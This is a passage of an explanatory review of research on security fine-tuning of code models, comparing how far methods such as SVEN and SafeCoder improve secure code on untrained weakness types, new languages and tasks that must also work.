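# Does security fine-tuning of code models generalize to new weakness types, new languages and real software tasks?

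## What does security fine-tuning change, and what would count as generalization?

Code models are language models that write programs from a description or continue a program that someone has begun. Much of their code works in normal use but is unsafe, because an attacker can make it fail by sending input that no ordinary user would send. Security fine-tuning aims to make such code rarer by training an existing model further on a fairly small collection of programs chosen for their relevance to security. The collection covers some kinds of flaw, a few programming languages and mostly short functions. People will use the model for much more than this, so the value of the training depends on how far its effect extends beyond the examples.

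Researchers sort the flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue, which gives each type of software weakness a number. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which a program puts a user's input directly into the text of a database query, so a user can change what the query does by typing a fragment of SQL. CWE-326 is inadequate encryption strength, for example a key that is too short. The types are not fully separate. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of secure code generation, that a single principle, such as checking untrusted input, applies to many CWEs, and that a single CWE can call for several principles.

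### Why code models write insecure code

Code models probably write insecure code mainly because of their training data. A model learns to write code by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of existing programs. That body contains a lot of unsafe code, and the model learns common patterns whether or not they are safe. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, give this as the reason every untuned model they tested often produced vulnerable programs. The next stage of training, instruction tuning, teaches a model to follow requests. It helped only a little in the same tests, and there is no strong reason to expect more, because its examples reward answers that do what the user asked, and users seldom ask for security.

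Lack of security knowledge explains less of the insecure code that models write than one might expect. Patir and colleagues built 6,382 questions from 456 rules in two established catalogues of secure coding practice. Current models scored far above chance on these questions but did much worse when they had to write secure programs. A July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov, funded by Checkmarx, a company that sells application security products, found a similar result. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in several cases a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote the vulnerable version.

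Asking for security in the prompt did not close the gap either. In Kabanov's tests, a plain instruction to follow good security practice improved results on tasks in existing repositories by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Adding a threat model (a list of the ways an attacker might abuse the program) before the code and a security review after it helped more, but these steps took four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. Training is attractive by comparison because developers do it once and users need not remember to ask for security.

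### How often current models fail

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks of different sizes, giving 450 tasks across seven languages and 24 CWEs. The instructions describe what the software should do and never mention security. Hidden tests check whether the program works and replay an attack against it while it runs. Six leading models, each working as an agent that could build and run its code, produced working programs for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced programs that were both working and secure for 25.1%. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose own model was one of the six and also helped write the tests and task descriptions. That model ranked in the middle of the six, so any advantage was probably small.

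Veracode (2026), which sells code scanners, announced a milder figure on 29 October 2026. Models passed its security check on 62% of tasks on average, with a best score of 73%. The tasks are much smaller than those of Wu and colleagues. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes tasks in which a model completes one function from a comment. Each function can be written safely or unsafely, and Veracode's own static analyzer (a program that searches code for flaws without running it) checks the result. There were 80 tasks, five for each pairing of four languages with four CWEs.

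The average hides very large differences between weaknesses. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, reports October pass rates of 87.4% for weak cryptography, 83.7% for SQL injection, 18% for cross-site scripting (untrusted text that ends up as live code in a web page) and 12.6% for log injection (untrusted text that ends up in a log file). Vonk also noticed that these four figures average 50.4%, not 62%, and that Veracode tested 18 models in October but only 11 in July. The reported rise from 56% to 62% is therefore hard to interpret. The differences between weaknesses are a more reliable finding, and they affect how much training can help. A model that already avoids SQL injection five times out of six has little room to improve there, but far more on log injection.

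### Training on pairs of secure and insecure programs

The simplest way to teach the difference between secure and insecure code is to show the model two versions of the same program. SafeCoder, the method of He and colleagues, uses examples that contain an instruction and two programs that fulfil it, one secure and one insecure. One instruction asks for a Python function that generates an RSA key. RSA is a widely used encryption scheme, and its keys should be at least 2048 bits long. The two programs are identical except for the key length, which is 2048 bits in the secure program and 1024 in the insecure one. Most pairs differ by more than one number, but on average the differing tokens make up only about 9% of a program.

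SafeCoder concentrates the training on those tokens. A standard text-comparison tool finds where the two programs differ, and from the result the method builds a mask for each program, a row of ones and zeros with a 1 at each token that bears on security and a 0 everywhere else. Write i for the instruction, oₜ for the token at position t, and mₜ for the mask at that position. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, has one part for each program:

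secure program: −Σₜ mₜ · log P(oₜ | i, earlier tokens)

insecure program: −Σₜ mₜ · log(1 − P(oₜ | i, earlier tokens))

The first part of the loss shrinks as the model gives more probability to the tokens that make the code secure, and the second shrinks as it gives less probability to the tokens that make the code insecure. The mask is 0 for the rest of the program, so those tokens add nothing to the loss.

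As an invented example, suppose each key length is one token and the model gives 2048 a probability of 0.3 and 1024 a probability of 0.6 where the length belongs. The two parts of the loss are then −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 and −ln(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.92, for a total of 2.12. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the total falls to about 0.16. The import line and the function header contribute nothing to the loss before or after training.

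He and colleagues tested the masks and the penalty on insecure tokens by removing each one and scoring the models on weakness types that the training data covered. Without the masks, the share of programs in which the analyzer found no targeted flaw fell from 92.1% to 79.9% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 80.3% for Phi-2. Without the penalty, it fell to 87.0% and 79.0%, respectively. Both parts seem to matter, although the evidence comes from only two small models.

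Training on security examples alone could make a model worse at other tasks, so SafeCoder mixes them with ordinary instruction-tuning data, which is 5 or 12 times larger. Each training step draws one example from the mixture and applies the security loss if it is a security example, or the ordinary loss if it is not.

To collect the pairs from programmers' own repairs, He and colleagues started with more than 145 million commits (recorded changes to code) in public GitHub projects. They kept the roughly 150,000 whose messages contained words typical of a security fix and which changed at most two files and 40 lines. They then ran CodeQL, a static analyzer, on each project before and after the change, and kept a commit only if CodeQL found a given type of flaw before it and none after. CodeQL could process about 25,000 of the projects, and 1,211 fixes met this condition. After rebalancing,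 465 examples remained, in 23 CWEs and six languages. They told GPT-4, a language model, to write an instruction for each pair without mentioning security. Adding an older hand-checked set brought the total to 1,268 examples in 25 CWEs.

This procedure yields clean examples, but it limits the training data to flaws that CodeQL can detect and a small edit can repair. Flaws that arise from how several parts of a program interact will rarely meet both conditions.

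Prefix tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a small set of vectors placed before the prompt, which influence everything the model writes. According to Patir and colleagues, SVEN, a forerunner of SafeCoder, uses this method to learn a separate prefix for each property, such as "secure", from curated fixes, whereas SafeCoder trains the model itself.

### Four kinds of transfer

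The RSA pair directly trains a model only to prefer one number to another at one place in one kind of program. The masked loss includes nothing about attackers or why a short key is dangerous. But the same weights produce all of the model's output, so the change may spread, and experiments have to measure how far. Transfer here means improvement on kinds of cases that were not in the security training data.

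Suppose a model's security training included SQL injection examples only in Python. Each example paired an insecure program, which joined the user's input to the query text, with a secure one, which passed the input separately as a parameter so that the database could never read it as a command. If the model is then asked for a Python function that looks up a customer by name and uses a parameter, that does not show transfer, because the training covered this case.

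A test of transfer to a held-out weakness could use a different Python task, such as writing a function that compresses a file whose name a visitor supplies. The risk there is command injection (CWE-78), where the visitor's text reaches the operating system's command line. The fix resembles the one for SQL injection because both keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so an improvement would be moderately good evidence of generalization. An improvement on RSA key lengths would be better evidence, because using a longer key has nothing in common with the SQL fix except that both make the code more secure. Held-out weaknesses can therefore be similar to the training data or very different from it, and you can't tell which from their CWE numbers.

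In a new language, the weakness is the same but the code around it is different. If the customer lookup is written in Java, for example, its parameters go through library calls with different names. Fine-tuning might still help there if the model had learned to keep data out of the query text, but it would not help if the model had only learned to prefer certain Python tokens.

Rewording the prompt seems like the easiest case, because the programming language and the weakness stay the same. The training instruction might have read "write a function that selects a customer by name". A real user might write that the sales team needs a search box, or paste in half-finished code that already builds the query by joining strings. If the model then reverts to unsafe code, it has learned to avoid the weakness only for a certain style of request.

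Transfer to a larger task keeps the same language, Python, and the same weakness, SQL injection, but makes the database query a small part of the work. The user asks for the whole server side of an online shop, in which customer search is one of thirty operations, or asks an agent to add the search to a project with hundreds of files. The request doesn't single out the query, so the model has to write it safely while handling the rest of the task. The untrusted input may also pass through several other functions before it reaches the query.

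A clean test would change one of these things at a time, but many tests change several. A task in an existing repository may bring in a new language, an unfamiliar CWE and a long specification, and if the model fails, there is no way to tell which was responsible. Other tests stay so close to the training data that they cannot measure transfer. The main evaluation of He and colleagues had 60 scenarios, with at least one for each combination of CWE and language in the data they collected. Their headline figure, about 90% secure code, therefore measures performance on CWEs and languages covered in training. On a separate set of untrained CWEs, they found no consistent gain.

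### Three measures

Studies of secure code use three main measures. The oldest is the security rate. To calculate it, He and colleagues have a model write 100 programs per scenario, then discard those that don't parse or compile and use CodeQL to check the rest for the flaw in question. The security rate doesn't measure whether the programs do their job, which the two newer measures check with functional tests.

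Suppose a model writes 100 programs, all of which compile. Sixty pass the functional tests, and 45 of those also pass the security tests. The analyzer agrees with the security tests on all 60. It finds no flaw in 35 of the 40 programs that fail the functional tests, perhaps because those programs never reach the database.

| Measure | Counts | Out of | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rate | programs in which the analyzer finds no targeted flaw | all programs | 80 of 100 = 80% |
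| Secure-and-working rate | programs that pass functional and security tests | all programs | 45 of 100 = 45% |
| Secure share of working code | programs that pass functional and security tests | working programs | 45 of 60 = 75% |

The last two measures are tied together by a simple product:

secure-and-working rate = working rate × secure share of working code

In the example, 60% × 75% = 45%. The security rate is not used in the product because it also counts broken programs that pass the security tests. Wu and colleagues note that an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test, so they treat the secure-and-working rate as their main result. Claude Fable 5 had the highest such rate, 25.1%. The six models' working rates ranged from 73.6% to 91.3%, so roughly 27% to 34% of Claude Fable 5's working programs were secure.

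People often confuse what a percentage is a share of. Lagonsin reports that in Kabanov's study, 24% to 36% of all answers were both working and secure. The summary of Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* gives the same 24% to 36% as the secure share of the working code. With working rates of 83% to 95%, the second reading would mean that between 20% and 34% of all answers were both working and secure. That reading also fits better with Lagonsin's statement that two-thirds to three-quarters of the working answers contained the flaw.

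The secure share can also mislead because it counts only working applications, and which applications work changes from one run to the next. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested models on BaxBench, a set of tasks that call for a complete server application. Without any security guidance, 26 applications worked and 17 of those withstood every attack. In a run where the model received security requirements through a tool connection, 21 worked and 18 of those withstood every attack. The secure share rose from 65% to 86%, mostly because fewer applications worked, while the number of secure, working applications rose by only one.

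The best single test of generalization is the share of outputs that are both secure and working. This share should be higher on cases unlike the training data than it is for the same model trained in the same way but without the security examples. Many of the earlier experiments report only the share of outputs that are secure.

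## Do models avoid weakness types they were not trained on?

Two studies by largely the same group at ETH Zurich first tested this. SVEN (2023) improved security in many scenarios whose weakness types its training data did not cover, while SafeCoder (2024) improved it in almost none. Both studies are dated in one respect, because they used small models. SVEN's main test model, CodeGen-2.7B, solved only 14% of the short Python problems in a standard benchmark on its first attempt. But most later papers on secure code compare their methods with these two.

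### SVEN and its nine weaknesses

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, trained two prefixes for each model, one that steers it towards secure code and one that steers it towards insecure code. Each prefix adds only about 0.1% to the number of parameters. They trained on 803 pairs of functions from real security fixes, written in Python or C/C++. They inspected the fixes by hand because existing collections contained many mistakes. For example, an older collection listed one commit as a fix for path traversal, a flaw that lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder, but the commit only renamed a directory.

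The pairs covered nine CWEs. Four are common in web applications: SQL injection, command injection, path traversal and cross-site scripting. The other five are typical of C programs: reading outside a buffer, writing outside a buffer, using memory after freeing it, dereferencing a null pointer, and integer overflow. SQL injection made up a quarter of the programs.

He and Vechev measured the effect on trained weaknesses with 18 scenarios, two for each CWE. The model wrote 25 programs per scenario in each of ten runs with different random seeds. After removing duplicates, He and Vechev checked the programs with CodeQL, as the SafeCoder study later did. With the secure prefix, CodeGen-2.7B's overall security rate rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. The overall rate weights each scenario equally, however many valid programs it produced.

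They then ran the same model on 29 scenarios for 17 CWEs that were not in its training pairs. The security rate rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on the 12 scenarios for four of these CWEs, and from 49.1% to 57.3% on the 17 scenarios for the other 13. The table below shows where the gains came from. Its last column marks the weaknesses that SafeCoder's training data later included, which matters when comparing the two studies.

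| Held-out weakness in SVEN's test | Scenarios | Clear gains | In SafeCoder's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow (CWE-119) | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Wrong file permissions (CWE-732) | 3 | 0, and one drop | yes |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 3 | 2 | no |
| Faulty output escaping (CWE-116) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Cleartext storage (CWE-312) | 1 | 1 | no |
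| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Insecure temporary file (CWE-377) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| XML external entities (CWE-611) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | 2 | 1 | no |
| Seven others, including log injection and XPath injection | 9 | 0 | no |

Of the 29 scenarios, 11 improved clearly and 17 changed little. The security rate fell by 19.9 points in the remaining one, where the task is to write code that saves a file with restricted access.

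Some of the gains are on weaknesses similar to the trained ones. In MITRE's catalogue, CWE-119 is the parent category of two trained weaknesses, reading and writing outside a buffer. In the CWE-119 scenario that improved, the code must get an element from a fixed array, which requires the same index check as the trained scenarios.

The three deserialization scenarios are also nearly the same task. In each, the program reads a user-supplied file in YAML, a common format for settings. An attacker can hide commands in the file, and the Python library's ordinary loading function may run them, whereas `safe_load` only reads data. He and Vechev point out that no training program calls `safe_load`, but several call other functions whose names begin with `safe_`. They think this is the likely reason for the gain. If they are right, the model learned to prefer functions with such names, which would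 not help with a library whose safe function has an ordinary name.

Other gains are harder to explain this way. The model wrote safer code for hashing a password and wrote fewer passwords directly into its programs, although none of the nine trained weaknesses involves cryptography or stored passwords. In one scenario, the unmodified model often checked a login against the literal word "admin", while the model with the secure prefix more often read the correct password from a local file.

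Close resemblance to the training data did not guarantee a gain. XPath injection is almost the same flaw as SQL injection, with an XML document in place of the database, but the XPath scenario did not clearly improve. Neither did log injection or code injection. He and Vechev suggest that the training data lacked the relevant behaviour in such cases. This is plausible, but it means that a security expert cannot predict transfer from how similar two weaknesses look.

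The insecure prefix, trained to make the model write flaws, lowered the security rate by 22.3 points on the trained weaknesses, by 8.7 points on the 12 held-out scenarios and by 4.3 points on the other 17. Its effect therefore also spread to new weaknesses, but only weakly.

### SafeCoder and the transfer fraction

He et al. tested SafeCoder on 15 scenarios for ten CWEs outside its training data, all from SVEN's held-out list. For each model, they compared a version trained with the security examples to one given only ordinary instruction tuning.

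A simple way to compare the two studies is the transfer fraction, the gain in security rate on held-out weaknesses divided by the gain on trained ones. A fraction of 1 would mean that the training helped as much on new weaknesses as on those it covered, and 0 would mean that it did not help on new ones at all. For SVEN's 12 scenarios the calculation is

(77.1 − 53.4) / (92.3 − 59.1) = 23.7 / 33.2 ≈ 0.71

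| Method and model | Trained weaknesses | Held-out weaknesses | Transfer fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, CodeGen-2.7B, 12 scenarios | 59.1 → 92.3 | 53.4 → 77.1 | 0.71 |
| SVEN, CodeGen-2.7B, 17 scenarios | 59.1 → 92.3 | 49.1 → 57.3 | 0.25 |
| SafeCoder, StarCoder-1B | 62.9 → 92.1 | 61.4 → 57.4 | −0.14 |
| SafeCoder, CodeLlama-7B | 66.6 → 91.2 | 49.3 → 50.4 | 0.04 |
| SafeCoder, Phi-2 | 69.9 → 90.9 | 63.3 → 62.8 | −0.02 |
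| SafeCoder, Mistral-7B | 63.1 → 89.6 | 57.7 → 67.4 | 0.37 |

Pooling SVEN's 29 scenarios gives an average gain of 14.6 points on held-out weaknesses, which is 44% of the gain on trained ones. SafeCoder's four models gained an average of 25.3 points on trained weaknesses and 1.6 on held-out ones, or 6% as much, and only Mistral-7B had a clear held-out gain. In both studies, the models started no higher on the held-out scenarios than on the trained ones, so lack of room to improve does not explain the smaller held-out gains.

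### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways, and neither varied these one at a time. SVEN adds a prefix to a model that continues unfinished code, while SafeCoder changes the weights of models as it teaches them to follow instructions. Either difference could matter, but differences in the held-out lists and comparison models probably explain much of the gap.

The lists differ because SafeCoder trained on some of the weaknesses in SVEN's test. Of the 29 scenarios on SVEN's list, 14 concern weaknesses that SafeCoder trained on, and SVEN had clearly improved seven of those. SVEN had improved only four of the 15 scenarios left for SafeCoder's test, so SafeCoder was tested mostly on weaknesses where SVEN had also done badly. This problem will recur whenever researchers widen a training set and test on the remainder, because weaknesses that are easy to collect and check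 tend to enter the training data first.

The comparison models matter because ordinary instruction tuning can change security rates by itself. SVEN's baseline was the untuned CodeGen model. He et al. published results for StarCoder-1B on individual scenarios, including the three YAML scenarios that account for three of SVEN's 11 gains. Before any tuning, 28% to 35% of the model's programs in those three scenarios were secure. After instruction tuning with no security examples, all of them were. The password-hashing scenario rose from 30% to 97%. SVEN's gains may still reflect learning about security, since its prefixes were trained only on security fixes. But the StarCoder results show that a model can start choosing `safe_load` for reasons that have little to do with a general grasp of security.

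He and colleagues also ran an ablation that makes the two studies easier to compare, using SafeCoder's training method with only SVEN's data. Over all 60 of their main scenarios, StarCoder-1B reached 74.1%, against 92.1% with the full data. Phi-2 reached 69.2%, against 90.9% with the full data, so it did no better than with no security examples (69.9%).

Those 60 scenarios mix new weaknesses with new programming languages, so the totals cannot separate the two. The StarCoder-1B results by scenario can. Of the 60 scenarios, 30 concern the nine weaknesses in SVEN's data, and 18 of those 30 are in Python or C, the languages that the data covers. Another 14 scenarios are also in Python or C but concern weaknesses outside the data. Averaging the published figures for each group gives this comparison:

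| StarCoder-1B | No security examples | SVEN's data only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 scenarios, trained weaknesses, Python or C | 72.2 | 89.3 | 17.1 |
| 14 scenarios, held-out weaknesses, Python or C | 83.2 | 84.2 | 1.1 |

The transfer fraction is again about 0.06. This number needs caution because ten of the 14 held-out scenarios already scored above 95% without security training and had almost no room to improve. Of the other four, only the fixed-array scenario from CWE-119, which is closely related to two trained weaknesses, improved, from 57.1% to 78.7%. The remaining three, which concern certificate checking, key length and file permissions, stayed the same or fell by up to three points. So with SVEN's data and a better control, this one model shows transfer only to a closely related weakness.

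### A dozen scenarios is a small sample

He and Vechev tested SVEN on four held-out CWEs with up to 250 programs per scenario, and calculated confidence intervals from the repeated runs. Those intervals estimate how much the result would vary if the same model attempted the same scenarios again. The question here is how much it would vary with different scenarios, which generating more programs per scenario can't answer. For example, having the model write the password check 250 times gives a precise estimate of how it handles that task, but no information about how it handles file uploads.

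If a model writes secure code half the time and researchers sample 100 programs per scenario, as He and colleagues did, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points for one scenario and about 1.3 points for an average over 15 scenarios.

The differences between scenarios are much larger. He and Vechev published the number of valid and secure programs for each of SVEN's 18 trained scenarios, so one can work out the separate gains. They run from a loss of 11 points to a gain of about 85, with a standard deviation of roughly 32 points. If gains on held-out scenarios vary as widely, the standard error of an average over 12 scenarios is

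32 / √12 ≈ 9 points

and for 15 scenarios it is about 8 points. On that basis SVEN's 23.7-point gain is probably real, but another dozen scenarios could have produced anything from about 5 to 40. SafeCoder's gain of 9.7 points with Mistral-7B and its loss of 4 points with StarCoder-1B are both small enough to reflect the choice of scenarios. The estimate for SVEN's other 17 scenarios is likely to be tighter, because 12 of them barely moved.

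Even this is optimistic, since the calculation wrongly treats the scenarios as independent. A model that learns to use `safe_load` improves on all three YAML scenarios at once, a quarter of the 12. It would be fairer to say that the group tests four weaknesses, out of a catalogue that He and Vechev put at more than 400. They also kept only scenarios that CodeQL could check automatically, and for the 13 further CWEs only those where the models wrote plausible code, so the scenarios are not a random sample.

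A model's security rate on a single scenario can change sharply after training, even when the training data covers the weakness. SafeCoder's data included 23 Python examples of weak cryptography, but after training on them, StarCoder-1B's security rate on the password-hashing scenario fell from 97% to 3%. The data also covered SQL injection in Go, and the rate on a scenario testing it fell from 81% to 5%. In a set of 15 scenarios, one change of that size shifts the average by 5 or 6 points, which is larger than three of the four held-out changes that He and colleagues measured.

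### Covering more weaknesses with synthetic data

If transfer is weak, the obvious remedy is to train on more weakness types. SafeCoder's search through 145 million commits showed that real fixes are too scarce for this. Two later projects had language models write the training data instead.

In *PROSEC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) gave a general model a CWE and a programming language and asked it to describe situations in which programmers tend to make that mistake. The model then worked those situations into ordinary coding tasks without mentioning the flaw. For example, a task to find the first non-repeating character in a string became a request for a web page that displays this character next to the user's input, which invites cross-site scripting.

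The model under training then attempted these tasks, and a static analyzer flagged its insecure programs. The model repaired them with the analyzer's report in the prompt, and was then trained to prefer each repaired program to the insecure original. Xu and colleagues found that training on these pairs alone could lead a model to add security code where it does not belong, such as escaping text for a web page in a program that only prints to a terminal. So they added pairs that teach the opposite preference on ordinary tasks.

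Xu and colleagues found that training on ProSec's data reduced insecure code more than training on SafeCoder's data at the same stage. CodeLlama-7B's share of insecure programs fell from 52.0% to 26.0% with ProSec's data and to 40.3% with SafeCoder's. Phi-3-mini's share fell from 50.6% to 33.5% with ProSec's data and to 44.7% with SafeCoder's. ProSec's data set is about seven times larger. To test whether size explained the difference, they also trained Phi-3-mini on a random subset of ProSec's data that matched SafeCoder's in size. On a reduced test set, the insecure share was 33.1% with SafeCoder's data, 28.9% with the subset and 25.0% with all of ProSec's data, so about half of ProSec's advantage remained at equal size.

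These experiments provide little evidence about weaknesses that training did not cover, however. Xu and colleagues tested 38 combinations of language and CWE, chosen because they overlapped with SafeCoder's. This makes the comparison between the two training sets fair, but it excludes any weakness that only one of them, or neither, covered.

In *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this question, although that was not their aim. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write examples from MITRE's descriptions of 44 CWEs, and built two training sets. One contains 856 pairs of insecure and repaired programs but covers only 25 of the CWEs, because the models often failed to write the intended flaw or to repair it in a way that satisfied two static analyzers. The other contains 15,600 secure programs and covers all 44.

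The test, CWEBench, has 93 scenarios, also covers 44 CWEs, and uses CodeQL. To prevent leakage, Li and colleagues removed training programs that closely resembled test code. They did not exclude any CWE from training, so most of their result concerns new tasks for CWEs in the training data.

| Security rate on CWEBench | CodeLlama-7B | CodeGen2-7B | Mistral-7B | StarCoder-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
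| Before tuning | 47.6 | 48.8 | 51.5 | 55.4 |
| SafeCoder | 60.6 | – | 60.4 | – |
| 856 pairs, 25 CWEs | 64.4 | 49.0 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| 865 secure programs, all 44 CWEs | 61.9 | 49.1 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| 15,600 secure programs, all 44 CWEs | 69.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Two of the training sets in the table are nearly equal in size. The pairs leave 19 CWEs uncovered and the other set leaves none, yet their averages over the four models are 59.5% and 59.8%. This doesn't establish that the pairs help on the 19 CWEs they omit, because two other factors could explain the similar averages. The set with full coverage has 865 programs for 78 combinations of CWE and language, or about 11 for each, which may be too few to teach much. It also lacks the insecure programs that the pairs include, and that loss could have cancelled out a benefit from wider coverage. Separate results for the 25 covered and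 19 uncovered CWEs would settle the question, but Li and colleagues' published averages combine the two groups.

SafeCoder's tuning raised CodeLlama-7B's score on SafeCoder's own scenarios from 57.0% to 91.2%, a gain of 34 points. On CWEBench, the same model gained 13 points. Mistral-7B gained 34 points on SafeCoder's scenarios and 9 on CWEBench. CWEBench includes many weaknesses that SafeCoder's training data lack, but it also uses new scenarios and a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. Any of these differences could lower the score.

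Even with training examples for every CWE in the test, the best of the four models reached 69.8%, still well below 90%. Li and colleagues also tested the models on CWEval, a set of 119 tasks with functional and security tests. The share of solutions that were both secure and working rose from 8.9% to 22.9% for CodeLlama-7B and from 12.5% to 18.3% for Mistral-7B, but barely changed for the other two models.

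### Showing the model an example instead

*SecCoder* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses no training. It keeps a library of secure functions, and a separate model finds the one that most resembles the user's request. SecCoder then places that function in the prompt before the request. In the paper's example, the request is to return an element of an array. The retrieved function deals with disk drives, but it checks that the drive number is neither negative nor too large, and the code model then checks both limits for the array index. To cover a new weakness, a developer adds a repaired function to the library.

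SecCoder's comparison with SVEN is in effect another held-out test. SecCoder retrained SVEN on 723 pairs from a C and C++ collection, after removing every pair whose CWE appeared in the test, and then tested it on the nine CWEs that SVEN had originally learned. Averaged over five models, SecCoder scored 12.1 points above the unmodified models and 7.2 points above the retrained SVEN, so the retrained SVEN must have gained only about 5 points. CodeGen-2.7B gained 33 points when He and Vechev trained it on those same nine CWEs.

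That is a low transfer fraction, about 0.15, but the test put SVEN at a disadvantage. Eight of the 18 original scenarios for these CWEs are in Python, while the training pairs are in C and C++. Zhang and colleagues also drew the pairs at random from a collection that He and Vechev had found too unreliable to use without checking by hand.

SecCoder's advantage also needs qualifying, because the model had no training on the tested weaknesses but its retrieval library contained them. Retrieval therefore moves the problem of coverage from the training set to the library. Zhang and colleagues built the library from SVEN's original training data and did not test one that lacked the weakness being tested.

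The closest test is their comparison of the best-matching secure function with a randomly chosen one, which usually illustrates some other weakness. With CodeGen-350M, a random function raised the security rate from 58.2% to 67.4%, and the best match raised it to 75.3%. With the 2.7-billion-parameter version, a random function made almost no difference (59.3% without it and 58.8% with it), while the best match raised the rate to 72.8%. With the largest version, which has 6.1 billion parameters, a random function added about 2 points and the best match added 10. For the two larger models, most of the benefit came from choosing an example that resembled the request.

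## Does the gain survive when the code must work and the prompt is reworded?

Most of the gains described so far are in the security rate, which does not require a program to work correctly. He and Vechev tested whether the model could still program after SVEN, but on a separate set of short Python exercises. CodeGen-2.7B solved 11.7% of these on its first attempt with the secure prefix and 14.0% without it, a loss they considered acceptable. But the exercises rarely involve a database, a system command or a web page, so they are a poor test of the kinds of code that the prefix affects most.

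### How broken code passes a security check

A static analyzer searches for unsafe operations. For example, the CodeQL null-pointer query in SVEN's tests looks for uses of a pointer that might be null, so it finds nothing if the program never uses the pointer. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives two general cases of this: a program that returns a constant, and one that leaves out the requested operation.

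Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) found in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* that SVEN can produce code that counts as secure but does nothing. One prompt asked for a function that pings an address supplied by a visitor, which risks command injection. With SVEN's prefix, CodeGen wrote a few comments about the ping command's arguments but never wrote the command.

The security rate also counts duplicate programs only once. If a model writes the same insecure program nine times and a secure program once, its security rate is 50%, although a developer would get secure code one time in ten. Duplicates are common. In one of SVEN's array scenarios, about 20 of every 25 programs were duplicates, so the published rate is based on fewer than five distinct programs per run.

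### Testing function and security on the same programs

Fu and colleagues built CodeGuard+ to measure whether generated code is both correct and secure. The benchmark has 91 prompts in Python and C/C++ covering 34 CWEs. The prompts come from the same two collections that He and Vechev used, but Fu and colleagues rewrote many of them so that tests could check whether the program worked. For example, they clarified in one prompt that to "unsubscribe" an email address means deleting an entry from a database table. A program counts as secure only if neither CodeQL nor a second analyzer, Sonar, finds a flaw.

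The SVEN model in this test was CodeGen-2.7B with the prefix that He and Vechev released, so a poor reproduction cannot explain the results.

| CodeGen-2.7B on CodeGuard+ | No prefix | SVEN's secure prefix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 53.7 | 71.9 | +18.3 |
| Working rate | 49.9 | 43.0 | −6.9 |
| Secure share of working code | 40.9 | 51.8 | +10.9 |
| Secure-and-working rate | 26.1 | 29.1 | +3.1 |

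The rows do not multiply out exactly because the secure share is an average over prompts, and a prompt with no working programs counts as zero. The prefix makes working code more secure but also rarer, so most of the 18-point gain disappears when the code must also work. Changing the sampling method had a larger effect than the security training. The untuned model's secure-and-working rate rose from 26.1% to 33.8% when it kept 25 partial programs at a time and continued the more promising ones.

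The difference is largest on a cross-site scripting prompt, where the program has to greet a visitor by name on a web page. With the prefix, the security rate rose from 22.8% to 100%, but the secure-and-working rate fell from 18% to 4%. Since every distinct program written with the prefix passed the analyzers, only 4% must have worked at all. Part of this drop may come from a strict test that checks for the greeting, the name and an HTML tag. He and Vechev's example of a secure answer to the older version of this prompt neutralizes the name correctly but would fail this test because it returns plain text.

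Of the 91 prompts, 33 concern the nine weaknesses in SVEN's training data. On 11 of those 33, the prefix lowered the secure-and-working rate by 1 to 74 points without lowering the security rate. The 74-point drop came on the prompt about deleting an email address from a database. In the failure that Fu and colleagues published, the program opens the database and runs a query that contains only the word SELECT and a placeholder. It passes the email address separately, as the SQL injection fixes in the training data do, but the query does not do what the user asked. Fu and colleagues found such unfinished queries more often with the prefix than without it.

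That failure is consistent with how SVEN is trained. Like SafeCoder, it is trained mainly on the security-relevant tokens, and for the rest of the program its loss only keeps the model close to its original predictions. Nothing in the loss depends on whether the program runs. He and Vechev found that increasing the weight on security beyond a certain point badly reduced functional correctness, and they chose the weight that protects functional correctness separately for each model.

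### Deleted code

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) ran a similar test on two larger sets of Python tasks. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that don't require training the code model. Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding forces certain phrases into the program as the model writes it, such as the name of a safe function, and blocks others. PromSec scans the finished program, repairs what the scanner flags with a separate neural network, turns the repaired code into a new prompt, and repeats this until the scanner finds nothing.

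On the first set, 1,140 general programming tasks, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all lowered the secure-and-working rate compared with the untouched models. Constrained decoding clearly raised it on two of the five open models and lowered it on two others. Constrained decoding also had an advantage, because Dai and colleagues chose its constraints from the flaws that scanners had found in the untouched model's answers. PromSec lowered the rate even with GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, from 37.7% to 35.6%, and the working rate fell from 60.4% to 46.2%. The second set, 1,201 security tasks, is less informative because even GPT-4o alone solved only 8.7% of them and a language model wrote the tests.

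Dai and colleagues then traced what happened to individual programs. On the general tasks, the untuned DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote 146 programs that worked but contained a flaw. After SVEN's training, 69 of these became programs that passed the scanners but did not work. Dai and colleagues read these programs, and the equivalent ones for the other methods, and sorted the causes as follows.

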